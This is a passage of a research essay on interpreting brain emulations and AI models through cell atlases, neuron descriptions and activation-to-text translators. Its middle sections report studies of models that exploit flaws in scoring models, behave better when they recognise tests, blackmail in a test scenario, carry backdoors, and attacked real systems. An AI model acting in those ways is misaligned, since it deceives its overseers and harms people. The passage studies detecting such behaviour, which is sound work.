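Cell-type atlases cover whole brains but don't record the wiring. To make one, researchers take cells, or just their nuclei, from many small pieces of tissue and sort them into clusters by gene activity. Two mouse atlases, each with more than four million cells or nuclei, have 5,322 and 5,030 clusters. A merged version, described in the Allen Institute's *New Consensus Whole Mouse Brain Taxonomy Available for Download and Programmatic Access*, has 6,721 clusters nested within 414 larger subclasses. It lists each cluster's usual location and transmitter.

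The human atlas is less detailed. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* sorts more than three million cell nuclei into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. The nuclei came from about 100 dissections of three donors' brains after death. According to the Allen Institute's *Human Mammalian Brain Atlas (HMBA)*, the first release of a successor covers only the basal ganglia, a set of deep structures involved in movement and learning, in humans, macaques and marmosets.

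The number of clusters depends partly on how many cells researchers sequenced and how finely they chose to divide them. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* follows one family of inhibitory cells through a decade of studies. An early study found three types in the cortex and another found six. The number kept doubling or tripling from one study to the next, which caused "some consternation" in the field.

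Atlases of development add each cell's ancestry. In the fly, much of this can be recovered from an adult scan, because neurons descended from the same stem cell send their fibres into the brain in one bundle. Schlegel and colleagues used these bundles to assign 88 percent of the central brain's neurons to 183 half-lineages. The neurons in a half-lineage usually share a single fast-acting transmitter, and their number differed by only 3 percent on average between the two sides of the brain. Mammals have no such bundles, and Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute told The Scientist, in *A New Cell Atlas Helps Researchers Navigate the Developing Brain*, that atlases of developing brains "from mouse to human" are still being made.

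| Atlas | Animals or donors | What it records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | One female fly | Brain wiring, types, lineages, predicted transmitters | Nerve cord; 58 percent of synapses lack an identified partner |
| Joined female map | One female fly | Brain and cord wiring, links to muscles and organs | 82 percent of synapses lack an identified partner |
| Male nervous system | One male fly | Brain and cord wiring, types, sex differences | 60 percent of synapses lack an identified partner |
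| MICrONS | One mouse | Wiring and visual responses in 1 mm³ | Most axons unchecked |
| H01 | One patient | Wiring in 1 mm³ | Activity; nearly all axons unchecked |
| Mouse cell types | Many mice | Gene activity, location, transmitter | Wiring |
| Human cell types | Three main donors | Gene activity, rough location | Wiring, cell shape |

### Labelling one scanned brain

Nobody has scanned a whole human brain with electron microscopes and labeled its cells from the atlases, so estimates of the errors in such labeling have to come from different animals and methods.

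The interpreter would first align the scan with a reference brain. Alignment is imperfect even between two images of the same tissue. Bae and colleagues matched 2,934 landmarks by hand to find, in electron-microscope images, the cells they had recorded in the living mouse. The average remaining error was 3.8 micrometres, less than the width of a cell body. An automatic method then produced the same cell matches as human experts 83 percent of the time, or 90 percent after the team dropped the least distinct 30 percent of matches. Two people's brains differ far more than two images of one mouse's brain. In 1997 Timothy Andrews, Scott Halpern and Dale Purves found that the size of the primary visual cortex varied two- to threefold among human brains measured after death. Alignment could therefore show roughly where a cortical cell belongs in the reference brain, but could not pair it with a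 particular cell there.

Atlases also divide the brain into regions. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues used brain scans of 210 people to divide each half of the human cortex into 180 areas, then trained a program that detected 96.6 percent of these areas in other people. But the program relied partly on brain activity, which a scan of dead tissue does not contain. Interpreters could make up for this by running the emulation through the same tasks people did while being scanned.

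The harder step is matching cells to types without knowing their gene activity, since an electron microscope shows shapes and synapses but not RNA. Shape is a good start in the fly, but Schlegel and colleagues found it harder to transfer type labels to FlyWire from the hemibrain, an earlier partial map, than to match its neurons. Of 5,235 proposed types, 56 percent carried over cleanly and 13 percent had to be split or merged first. The team could not find the remaining types, roughly a third, again.

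Labels have transferred better since then. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 percent of the male's neurons to a type in an earlier map and revised the labels of about 4 percent of FlyWire neurons. They compare that 4 percent with the 44 percent of hemibrain types that needed revising before. The first percentage is of neurons and the second is of types, but the improvement is probably real, because each new brain exposes divisions that existed in only one animal.

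Connections can help distinguish cell types when shapes are ambiguous. Nern and colleagues describe two types, Pm2a and Pm2b, that look almost identical and overlap in size. When the team compared the cells' connection partners, the cells fell into two groups, each of which covered the whole field of view by itself, as one would expect of a genuine type. More than 99 percent of the optic-lobe types have a unique set of five strongest connections, but a single cell's strongest connections do not reliably identify its type.

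Bae and colleagues report that, in the mouse, the shape of the cell body and nucleus is enough to tell excitatory cells from inhibitory ones and to separate some inhibitory subclasses. Matching cells in electron-microscope images to types defined by gene activity is still a proof of concept, and only for inhibitory cells. An interpreter could therefore label the scanned person's neurons by broad family fairly confidently, but would be guessing for most of the 3,313 subclusters. Even if 97.5 percent of human neurons could be matched, as in the fly, about two billion would have no match.

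Human brain cell types seem to recur from person to person. In 2023 Nelson Johansen and colleagues studied cortex from 75 people who had undergone surgery for epilepsy or tumours, and assigned nearly all the cells to 125 types already known from that part of the brain. The proportions of the types and their gene activity varied between people, and age, sex, ancestry and disease explained only a minority of the variation. In a plot of their data in Technology Networks' *World-First Human Brain Atlas Reveals New Cell Types*, inhibitory cells appear more alike across people than excitatory ones.

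Connections between cell types carry over from one brain to another less reliably than the types themselves. Schlegel and colleagues found 53 percent of the hemibrain's connections between types in FlyWire too. A single-synapse connection had a 42 percent chance of appearing on a given side of FlyWire, while connections with more than ten synapses appeared over 90 percent of the time. Even so, the number of synapses varied widely. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had 29 on average in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13. The team warns that differences in connection strength of 30 percent or less may come entirely from errors in the maps.

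Transmitters can often be inferred from images, because synapses that release different transmitters look slightly different. In 2024 Nils Eckstein and colleagues reported that a network trained on images of fly synapses could choose among six transmitters with 87 percent accuracy for a single synapse and 94 percent for a whole neuron, where a majority vote across synapses corrects occasional mistakes. In mammals, excitatory and inhibitory synapses also look different. To identify a transmitter such as serotonin in a human scan, an interpreter would rely more on the cell's location, since the cells that make serotonin are in a few small clusters in the brainstem.

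Electrical properties are much less visible in an image. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel et al., 2026) estimates where each combination of gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour occurs in the mouse brain. The team built the atlas because existing ones lacked this information. Since it gives densities, a modeller can use it to find how common fast-firing cells are in a region, but not to determine whether a particular cell is one.

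The builders of an emulation would have to settle all this before anyone could interpret the emulation, and they would probably fill many gaps by giving every cell of a type the same values from an atlas. If an interpreter later found that cells of one type behave alike, the similarity might come from the atlas, so the interpreter would need to check which properties were measured in this person's brain.

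### How much information a label contains

An interpreter with no idea which of the 3,313 human subclusters a cell belongs to would learn the most from its label if all the subclusters were equally common. The label would then be worth

$$\log_2 3313 \approx 11.7\ \text{bits}$$

or about as much as the results of 12 coin tosses. But common labels tell an interpreter less than rare ones. If a share $p_k$ of cells belongs to cluster $k$, the average information in a label is

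$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

*Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* gives figures that set a limit on this average. In the atlas with 5,030 clusters, the ten largest hold 52.4 percent of the nuclei. It takes at most 1 bit to say whether a nucleus is in one of those ten. For the 52.4 percent that are, naming the cluster takes at most $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits. For the others it takes at most $\log_2 5020 = 12.3$. Therefore

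$$H \le 1 + 0.524 \times 3.3 + 0.476 \times 12.3 \approx 8.6\ \text{bits}$$

For a random human neuron, the same calculation gives a lower figure, about 3 bits if granule cells count as one type. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues estimated in 2009 that 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells.

By contrast, the human average of 2,000 synapses per neuron, at the 36 bits it takes to name each target, comes to 72,000 bits. Synaptic strengths add more. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that each could store about 4.7 bits, which would make another 9,400 per neuron. Cortical neurons have more connections than average. If a third of H01's cells are neurons, as its ratio of two glia to each neuron suggests, the sample has about 8,000 synapses for every neuron, or nearly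 300,000 bits for their targets alone. (A cleverer code would need fewer, since most connections are local, but nothing like as few as 12.)

Yet a few bits can rule out a great many hypotheses if they specify something on which those hypotheses differ. Suppose an interpreter knows where a neuron's 2,000 output synapses are but not whether they excite or inhibit. If each synapse's sign were independent, there would be $2^{2000}$ possibilities. With few exceptions, a mammalian neuron has the same sign at all its outputs, so a one-bit label settles all 2,000. The fly model had only 734 unknown values in large part because it similarly shared values within cell types.

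A rare label also narrows the search much more than the average label does. The locus coeruleus, a small blue patch in the brainstem, has roughly 50,000 neurons and supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, a transmitter involved in alertness. Learning that a neuron belongs there cuts the candidates from 86 billion to 50,000, which provides almost 21 bits of information.

The interpreters of an emulation would already have the synapses, their signs and as many recordings as they could make. A cell's label would let them look up every experiment on cells of that type, including experiments on mice that nobody could ethically repeat on a person. They would still have to work out for themselves what distinguished the cell from others with the same label. If the subclusters were equally common, each would contain 26 million neurons.

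### Hunger has a label, but a grandmother does not

Atlases are most useful where evolution has specified a cell's function. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson activated a group of cells in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, and within minutes the mice were eating voraciously. Humans have the same kind of cell, recognisable by the genes it expresses. An interpreter who found it in an emulation would have a strong hypothesis about what it does before recording anything. About 60 cell types in the basal ganglia are also conserved across 80 million years of mammalian evolution, according to the Allen Institute's *10x Whole mouse brain taxonomy (CCN20230722)*.

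Even innate circuits differ between individuals in ways an atlas has to record. Berg and colleagues compared their male brain with female brains and found 262 cell types that only males have, 69 that only females have, and 114 that differ in shape between the sexes. A map of one sex would omit some of the cells behind the other's courtship. However, more than 7,000 of the types they could compare looked the same in both sexes.

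*Linking structure and function* (2025) concludes that fly maps already show that researchers can predict function from structure. That is fair for many innate circuits, but not for the mushroom body, which stores memories of smells. Its Kenyon cells receive a largely random selection of odour signals. FlyWire has about 2,600 of these cells on each side, compared with 1,917 in the hemibrain. As Galili and colleagues explain, when a smell coincides with a punishment or reward, dopamine neurons change the strength of the synapses from the active Kenyon cells onto the output neurons, which make the fly approach or avoid the smell.

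An atlas can label nearly every part of this system, including the dopamine neurons that signal punishment and the output neurons that promote approach. But it cannot show what a particular fly has learned to avoid, because that depends on which Kenyon cells happened to receive the smell in that fly and which of their synapses have changed.

A person's memories, beliefs and skills pose the same problem on a larger scale. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from patients with epilepsy and found a neuron that responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly anything else they showed. A cell-type atlas might describe such a neuron as an excitatory cell of the medial temporal lobe, and would describe its neighbours the same way, whatever they responded to.

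An atlas could give some help with learned skills, because some of them settle in predictable places. People who can read, in whatever script, tend to have a patch near the bottom of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. Writing is too recent for this patch to have evolved for reading, so its position presumably depends on what the surrounding cortex already did and was connected to. An atlas could direct an interpreter to the patch, but it couldn't identify the cells that distinguish "form" from "from" or show whether the person reads Greek.

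### Atlases of artificial neurons

A brain atlas records where a cell is, what type it is and what it connects to, but usually covers little about what makes it fire. Researchers who interpret artificial networks also have atlases, but these describe what a model's neurons respond to, because the model's weights already contain its complete wiring.

Full access makes such atlases quick to produce. In 2020 OpenAI published Microscope, an online collection of images showing what excites the neurons in the main layers of eight image-recognition networks. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Most scored poorly, and only about 1,000 reached 0.8 out of 1. In 2024 the non-profit laboratory Transluce released descriptions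 of all 458,752 MLP neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's recent audits suggest that automatic descriptions have improved a good deal, but a description that covers only a neuron's inputs can still miss its effect, as with the neuron that promotes the word "John".

The drawback of these neuron atlases is that each applies to only one set of weights. FlyWire took decades of labour, but its labels also helped people annotate the next two flies. In the small GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, no more than 5 percent of neurons had a counterpart in a second model trained from a different random start. If the same is true of Llama, fewer than 23,000 of its neuron descriptions would have an equivalent in a version trained from a different random start, and somebody would have to find out which. If engineers have only trained the same model further, interpreters can rerun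 the text that used to activate each neuron and rewrite only the descriptions that no longer fit.

Interpreters could build a functional atlas of an emulation in much the same way. They would play it films and speech, record every neuron, train a network to predict the responses, and use that network to search for whatever excites each cell most. A language model could then draft a description of each cell, which researchers would test against new recordings. Neuroscientists have already trained a predictive network of this kind for the MICrONS mouse, and Ding and colleagues used it to compare the mouse's cells. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, researchers could adapt such a network to a new mouse with comparatively little data, and the features it learned for each MICrONS cell helped to predict the cell's anatomical type.

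Describing an emulation's neurons might cost more than recording them. Bae and colleagues showed their mouse about 84 minutes of video in each of 14 sessions, or roughly 20 hours. Giving a human emulation 20 hours of experience would cost about $80,000 at the lowest price and highest speed in the earlier estimate, and the recordings would cover every neuron at once. At a tenth of a cent each, descriptions of all 86 billion neurons would cost $86 million, so interpreters would probably begin with the regions they cared about, using an anatomical atlas to choose them.

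Such an atlas would be exactly right for the saved copy that the interpreters tested, but increasingly inaccurate for a copy that kept learning. Its entries for vision might help with the next person's emulation, as the mouse network did with the next mouse. Its entries for memories would not, but an emulated person, unlike a mouse, could help interpreters locate their own memories. Interpreters could ask the person to think of their grandmother's kitchen, note which cells became active, then restore the saved state and ask again.

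## Methods that read activity with little prior knowledge

A functional atlas describes what drives each cell or neuron separately. An interpreter could instead ignore the individual parts and train a network to translate the system's activity into words. If the translator were good enough, it might hardly matter whether the interpreter had started with a transformer's equations or an anatomist's labels. Anthropic built such a translator for language models in 2026, and neuroscientists have built more limited ones for human brain activity.

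### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's translator, called a natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It requires three copies of the same language model. The first, the target, stays frozen. The interpreter runs the target on some text, takes the residual stream vector at one token and one layer, and rescales it to length one to get the activation $h$.

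The second copy, the verbalizer $V$, receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the interpreter replaces its embedding with a scaled-up $h$. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor $R$, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation:

$$z \sim V(h), \qquad \hat{h} = R(z), \qquad \text{loss} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

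The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a better reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20 to 40 percent of the variance was still missing.

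Plain copies of the target did not work at first. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a text broke off. This step alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, the translator now starts from one model's guesses about what another represents, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

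The loss does not require the explanation to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score rose. To check for a code in the finished translators, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

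### Rhymes, audits and hidden suspicions

Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this plan affected the second line, the team edited the explanation, changing rabbits to mice, "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Opus's residual stream. When they added it at sufficient strength, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

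Adding a vector made from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something that influenced the answer, though the behaviour was brittle and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

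The translator has also helped solve a practical problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the foreign language long before the model wrote in it, which led the team to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in the training data but not the responses. They then found such data.

In a more demanding test, an AI agent had to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from invented documents that these models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The auditor won if it discovered the motive shared by the odd behaviours. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the translator won 12 to 15 percent of the time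 without seeing the training data. Auditors without the translator won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The translator helped auditors find the motive, but not significantly more of the behaviours. It gave no benefit when the auditor could search the pretraining documents, where the invented study was easy to find.

Anthropic has also used the method to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested on 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified coding problems and in less than 1 percent of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The rate generally fell when the team rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and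 it changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from thoughts of testing.

These percentages are more useful as comparisons than as measurements. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the translator detected suspicion less often than it appeared explicitly in the model's own reasoning. The 50 sampled tokens probably missed the short passages containing it, but even tokens next to those passages showed no sign of it.

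### How an explanation can be wrong

The explanation of the couplet also quoted a line about painting in a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The inventions are sometimes related to the text. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the translator might name an unmentioned historical source from the right dynasty. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

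A good reconstruction does not show that every claim in the description is true. Some false claims help the reconstructor recover the real activation, so training may not remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the passage did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. This makes sense because naming the wrong book about the right dynasty still points the reconstructor in roughly the right direction.

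An interpreter can check the verbalizer's claims about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they need the verbalizer for claims about the model's reasoning, which they cannot check that way. Because the verbalizer is a language model, it can add plausible inferences that the activation does not contain. It may also leave out what it cannot put into words. For instance, a model with a planted backdoor might not be able to describe the trigger, even though another method could detect it.

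Asking the translator direct questions does not solve this. Anthropic has trained related models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations, and they gave the best results on three of four auditing tasks. But with the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question could shift scores by 10 percent either way. Questions also suggest answers, so an oracle asked whether the model represented the user as Russian can guess, whereas an unprompted explanation that mentions Russian is harder to dismiss.

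### Design knowledge inside the translator

Natural language autoencoders rely on several facts about transformers, though they make no use of attention heads, MLP neurons or the equations that connect them. The residual stream carries everything one layer passes to the next, so a single vector is worth translating. That vector has the same number of dimensions as a token's embedding, so it fits into the verbalizer's prompt. Both halves of the translator also start with weights copied from the target model, which makes it easier for them to learn to read its activations. In a model with several parallel streams, such as DeepSeek-V4, researchers would first have to decide which stream or mixture to translate.

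Interpreters also have to choose which layer to read, and they can't work out the right one from the equations. In the auditing game, the successful translator read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier mechanistic work had located a feature for the scoring models' flaws. Translators trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits, such as the chocolate, but never the motive behind them. An interpreter without the earlier result might have chosen the wrong layer and concluded that the motive was absent.

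The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, uses the model's equations more directly to read activations. It averages the model's gradients over many tokens to get one matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix helps to show which concepts the model represents there. This method can't produce a written explanation, but it leaves much less room for fabrication.

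### Two laboratories change course

Enthusiasm for complete mechanistic explanations has declined while such tools have succeeded. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They were disappointed by the progress of that work, including their own. The obstacles included superposition, persistent errors in sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, in which models work around a disabled part. They now preferred to start with a practical problem and try the simplest method first.

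Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model had shown no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers subtracted the model's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a matched prompt about being tested, then subtracted the resulting vector from its residual stream. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 percent of the time. Nanda said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the ambitious work had been essentially useless for this problem.

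Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Its long-term aim had been to decompose networks into parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now prioritising work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating activity into text was proving tractable. Claude Mythos 5.2 was also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes was becoming a weaker safeguard. Lindsey argues that this makes monitors that inspect a model's activations directly more urgent. Anthropic also needed to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems.

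Both decisions are evidence that exact equations and full access have not been enough to explain large models completely, at least not at a speed that the laboratories find useful. They are much weaker evidence that knowing the architecture doesn't help. The vector that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet's activity worked because the residual stream is a sum, which interpreters knew from the design. The choice also depends on deadlines. Nanda, Engels and colleagues particularly value work that proves useful within two to five years, but they say that ambitious reverse-engineering should not stop. Someone with an emulation and several decades might reasonably choose differently. Not everyone in the field shares the pessimism, either. Cammarata wants interpreters to return to studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running large numbers of experiments.

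### Decoders for human brains

Neuroscientists began with less access but had a more pressing reason to translate activity, because some patients cannot speak. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford implanted four small arrays of electrodes in the brain of a woman whose speech ALS had made unintelligible. As she tried to talk, an artificial neural network converted her brain activity into probable speech sounds, and a language model assembled these into sentences. The system produced 62 words a minute and got about a quarter of them wrong. The following year, a team at the University of California, Davis reached 97.5 percent accuracy with another patient.

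These decoders contain no account of how the brain produces speech, but researchers still use anatomy to decide where to put the electrodes. The Stanford team placed two arrays in a strip of cortex involved in moving the face and mouth, and two in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with producing speech. Anatomy had narrowed the search to a few square centimetres, but nearly all the useful signals came from the first pair.

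A 2023 decoder by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues is closer to Anthropic's method. Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, and the team trained a model to predict each person's brain activity from the words. To decode a new recording, the team used a language model to propose continuations and kept those whose predicted activity best matched the scan. Like the reconstructor, the predictive model turns text back into activity so that the text can be checked against the original activity.

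The output captured the gist rather than the words. When a volunteer heard a speaker say she did not have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive. The decoder also produced similar text from each of several brain regions separately. This is convenient for decoding, but it does not show which region, if any, the person depends on to understand the story.

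A decoder trained on one volunteer failed on another, and volunteers could defeat decoders trained on them by silently counting or naming animals. In 2025 Tang and Huth adapted a decoder to new people using about an hour of scans, taken while each person either listened to stories or watched silent films. They matched the new person's brain responses to those of someone already scanned, so researchers can transfer a decoder to another brain without explaining how either brain works.

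### From responses back to cell types

The mouse offers a similar result at the level of single cells. Ding and colleagues compared the cells of the MICrONS mouse using a foundation model of its visual cortex, which Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published in 2025. (A foundation model is one that researchers train on a large body of data and then adapt to new uses.) A shared core, trained on recordings from several mice watching natural videos, turns each video into a set of features. For each cell $i$, the model learns a position $p_i$ in the image and a weight for each feature:

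$$\hat{r}_i(t) = g\Big(\sum_k w_{ik}\, f_k(p_i, t)\Big)$$

Here $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ at that position and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. To adapt the model to a new mouse, the team kept the core and fitted the parts specific to that animal. The model then predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training data, such as moving dots and noise patterns.

The team gave the model no information about cell types, cortical layers or wiring. They did give it data on where the mouse's eyes were pointing, how wide its pupils were and whether it was running, and they built in the assumption that the same features are useful all over the image. After fitting the model, they used each cell's weights $w_{ik}$ to predict its anatomical type, which other researchers had determined from the shape of its dendrites in electron-microscope images. The predictions were much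 better than chance.

At first sight this conflicts with the earlier finding that a pyramidal cell's type says little about what the cell responds to. But prediction can be easy in one direction and hard in the other. Suppose there are two types of cell. Cells of type A prefer fast movement and cells of type B slow movement, and each cell also prefers one of eight angles, all equally common. A recording of a cell's preferences reveals its type with certainty. Knowing its type reveals the preferred speed but leaves all eight angles possible. Information theory expresses this as

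$$I(T;F) = H(T) - H(T\mid F) = H(F) - H(F\mid T)$$

where $T$ is the type, $F$ the response and $H$ the uncertainty about each in bits. The shared information $I$ is 1 bit in both directions. That is all of the uncertainty about type, but only a quarter of the 4 bits of uncertainty about the response.

Interpreters who could record every cell of an emulation could therefore infer some of an atlas's labels from activity alone, and those labels would add little to what they knew about the cells' responses. But anatomists would first have to label enough cells in another brain to train the classifier. A label would also still link a cell to facts missing from the recordings, such as how a drug affects cells of that type.

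### A translator for an emulated person

Applying Anthropic's method directly to an emulated brain would require two more copies of the emulated person. One would describe patterns of activity injected into their brain, the other would try to re-create the patterns from the descriptions, and training would adjust both copies' synapses until they did this well. There is an obvious ethical objection to this. Nobody knows where to inject the patterns either, because a brain has nothing like the slot in a transformer's prompt that is exactly the right size for an activation.

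Interpreters would more likely use a language model as the verbalizer and a separate network to predict brain activity from text, as Tang and colleagues did. They would have to train both on many pairs of text and activity, since a language model's earlier training doesn't prepare it to read neurons. The emulation would take 111 hours to hear a million words of speech at 150 words a minute. Running it for that long would cost about $440,000 at the lowest price and highest speed in the earlier estimate, which is not prohibitive.

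The volume of activity is a greater problem. If a transformer has a 10,000-dimensional stream, its translator receives 10,000 numbers for each token. If interpreters recorded all 86 billion neurons every 10 milliseconds, they would collect about 3.4 trillion numbers for each spoken word. They would have to select only some regions, and would need anatomy to do so sensibly.

They would also have to decide which parts of the activity are most important to reconstruct. The score used for language models weights all variation equally. In mice, signals about movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain. If people are similar, text about the emulated person's posture might improve the reconstruction more than text about their beliefs, and training would favour text about posture. Large parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, may do little that anyone could describe in words.

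Even a method that translates activity into fluent text would need checking against something other than its own reconstruction. When Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's rigged answer of 492 and reported the correct 491, the method's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that result. They also mentioned deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used an attribution graph, which showed that features from the model's earlier calculation had outweighed those from the calculator's output. The references to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the team took them as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive.

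An emulated person could comment on the translation, but people can be wrong about their own reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice. When asked to explain their choice, some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. If interpreters trained a translator on reports like these, it would learn to give the same mistaken reasons, and the person would confirm them. With an emulation, interpreters could go back to the moment before the choice, silence the cells that represented the earrings, and see whether the choice changed. To know which cells to silence, they would need at least a rough account of how seeing a face leads to a preference.
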